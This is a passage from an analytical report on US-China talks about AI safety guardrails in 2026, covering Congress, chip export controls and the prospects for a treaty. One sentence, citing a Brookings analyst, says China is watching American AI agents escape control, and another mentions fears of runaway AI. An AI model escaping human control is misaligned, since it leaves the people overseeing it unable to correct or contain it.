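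The promise probably won't interfere with American plans. On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a new command for autonomous warfare, and Bessent told CNBC that the promise had "nothing to do with competition." *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the United States "must stay ahead." The Chinese army has its own reasons to keep the promise vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the army wants AI to speed up military decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do.

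Trump made a larger but even vaguer announcement on November 20. He told reporters that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super." WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), an NPR report, calls this a new move for Trump but notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes." But in Shenzhen he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation." He may see a deal with one rival, made on his own terms, as different from rules made by an international body.

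Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, had introduced two bills in June on human judgment in military AI. Frudd reports that neither has passed. If enacted, the first, the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, could bind the Pentagon to something close to Trump's promise whether or not China kept its side.

Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had signed the September letter, wanted Congress to go much further. VOA reported that she responded to an essay on superintelligence by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence without waiting for 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has worked on a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with advice from ControlAI, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. ControlAI's Connor Leahy wants an international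 regime in which the United States and China monitor each other.

Members of Congress who want international limits on AI have relied mostly on letters and public appeals. These help a president who wants support, but one who doesn't can ignore them. A law could require the president to seek an agreement or report on his efforts, but courts might strike down a requirement to negotiate because he controls diplomacy.

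### Military talks and the December summit

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia. As of early December, neither government had published the terms of the "joint guardrails."

Officials have made steadier progress on military contacts. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defense officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to discuss crisis communications. Another group met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 to reduce the risk of dangerous encounters. But a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing revealed after the September summit, has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it.

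The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said on December 1 that the administration remained open to "a deal of some kind." The Korea Times lists nuclear risks, UN reform, energy supplies and the powers of international courts, but not AI, as the main subjects of the joint statement Trump and Xi made with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen.

### Republicans and the China committee

Republican critics have objected mostly to what Trump might give China, and less to his talking to Xi. On CBS's *Face the Nation*, Moolenaar discussed the planned meeting with Xi and Putin and said it was important to talk about reducing nuclear risks, though he didn't expect any agreements. He was much harsher about Nvidia, accusing its chief executive of ignoring a threat to national security.

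His remarks were about nuclear weapons, so they don't prove that he supports the AI talks. But if the House's most prominent China hawk can accept a meeting with Xi and Putin about nuclear risks, he might also accept one about AI accidents. Lankford went further and supported an agreement. Republicans might be less patient if a Democratic president held the same talks, because hawks find it easier to make deals with an enemy and many Republicans are reluctant to criticize Trump.

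Moolenaar may soon lose his main platform, the House China committee, which will close unless the next House renews it. The House created the committee in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65, with 146 Democrats in favor. On November 9 he urged the next House to keep it, according to VOA's *Moolenaar urges next Congress to continue bipartisan China committee* (2026). Closing the committee would remove a source of hearings and investigations hostile to cooperation, but it wouldn't remove the votes for restrictions on China, because other committees handle most of the important bills.

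### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress. Lau and colleagues reported that, as of December 1, Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and Republicans 173, leaving three unaccounted for. With 259 members, Democratic leaders could lose 41 votes and still pass a bill in the House without any Republicans.

A treaty with China would be much harder. If all 100 senators voted and every Democrat supported it, the president would need 11 of the 44 Republicans, or a quarter of them. That isn't implausible, since 13 Republicans voted for New START in December 2010, after Barack Obama agreed to modernize American nuclear weapons.

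Supporters would need one more Republican vote for each Democrat who opposed the treaty. If Blumenthal were the only Democrat opposed, they would need 12 Republicans. If ten Democrats, including Blumenthal, voted no because they distrusted China, supporters would need 21, nearly half of the Republicans in the Senate.

Absences lower the number of votes a treaty needs, since the Constitution counts only senators who vote. If six Republicans stayed away, the treaty would need 63 of the remaining 94 votes, and only seven Republicans would have to support it. A senator who doesn't want to block a deal with Beijing or be seen voting for it could help by missing the vote.

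Democrats have promised closer oversight of AI companies, and many of their voters want rules on AI. Such rules could also strengthen the incident channel. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would expand the reporting of safety incidents. She may advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, who had not yet accepted the changes.

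But many of the same Democrats want to keep American chips out of China. Nine months before Meeks led the House letter calling for talks, he demanded the license records for the H200 sales. Cantwell asked for a formal agreement with Beijing after warning presidents not to use export controls in trade negotiations. Both are the senior Democrats on their committees and would normally become chairs in January. Elizabeth Warren, the co-author of a chip export ban, would normally become chair of the Senate Banking Committee.

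A member of Congress who fears powerful AI can want both a hotline for accidents and fewer chips in a rival's data centers without contradiction, but the combination is awkward for a president. The new majority would welcome more ambitious safety talks but would object to loosening chip export controls, the concession Xi most wants in return. It would also investigate how the administration had handled chip exports, so any official who had offered Beijing chips could expect a subpoena.

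Democrats have not decided who would lead this work in Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some future committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their authority. Chris Van Hollen, who favored a joint committee of both chambers, lost the contest for Senate leader to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer hasn't given his view. Without a single committee, a president might have to explain the same offer separately to the Foreign Affairs, Commerce, Banking and Armed Services committees.

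### Whether Congress kept the offers small

None of the six cases contains a clear example of Congress stopping or reducing an offer. If it had, there should be some sign, such as a president withdrawing a proposal after a hostile hearing or an official saying that the Senate would never accept it. In September, the members who wrote letters were mostly asking for more than Trump offered.

Trump's own preference explains much more. He opposed new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that earlier that month he had repeatedly rejected calls to slow development and called concern about AI's dangers a "hoax." He hardly needed Congress to persuade him, though its members had used the race argument for years and may have helped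 make it respectable.

His change of tone in November supports this explanation. Between September 24 and November 20, he went from leaving AI where it was to promising guardrails with Xi, though the members of Congress were the same. The midterms may have influenced him, since voters had just rejected much of what the AI industry wanted. The technology outages that led him to replace the White House cyber director, which WGCU mentions, may have influenced him too. In either case, the pressure led him to offer more.

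The Los Angeles Times reported that his advisers were also divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, and senior officials doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Those doubts would limit what any president could offer, even with a supportive Congress. An alert channel mostly avoids this problem because the government that receives a warning can usually check it, although it can't tell when the other government has withheld one.

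China's willingness to cooperate is harder to judge. Trump said that China also wanted to leave AI alone, but Xi's remarks that day suggested otherwise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China has become more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind and as it watches American AI agents escape control. But Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, doubts that Beijing would want to negotiate limits while it believes it is at a disadvantage.

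Neither view has had a proper test, because none of the six offers asked China to slow its AI development. In an article published before the summit, China's spy chief warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that this matched private thinking in Xi's government. If Xi's government believes this, it has a reason to accept some limits, but not necessarily limits that would keep China behind the United States.

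Congress could still have affected the offers without leaving much evidence, if officials never proposed what they expected it to reject. The administration has not asked for a treaty, money for joint work or permission to share models, all of which would give Congress more power over the outcome. It could have avoided these requests partly because it doubted Congress would approve them, but Trump's opposition to international regulation would be enough to explain the choice.

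Chips are the main exception. Members of both parties pressed the administration to give China less, and its November 16 rule on overseas data centers did so. Four days later, Trump said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, WGCU reported. The scandal at Nvidia and divisions in the cabinet also pushed him in this direction, so Congress was only partly responsible.

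These restrictions could also reduce the safety offers if Beijing insists on chips in return for promises on AI, which it had not openly done by the Shenzhen summit. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's account of the meeting, held only three days after the new rule, pledged greater cooperation on AI. But China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, and Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Xi's team needed to negotiate hard before the Miami summit to stop further controls.
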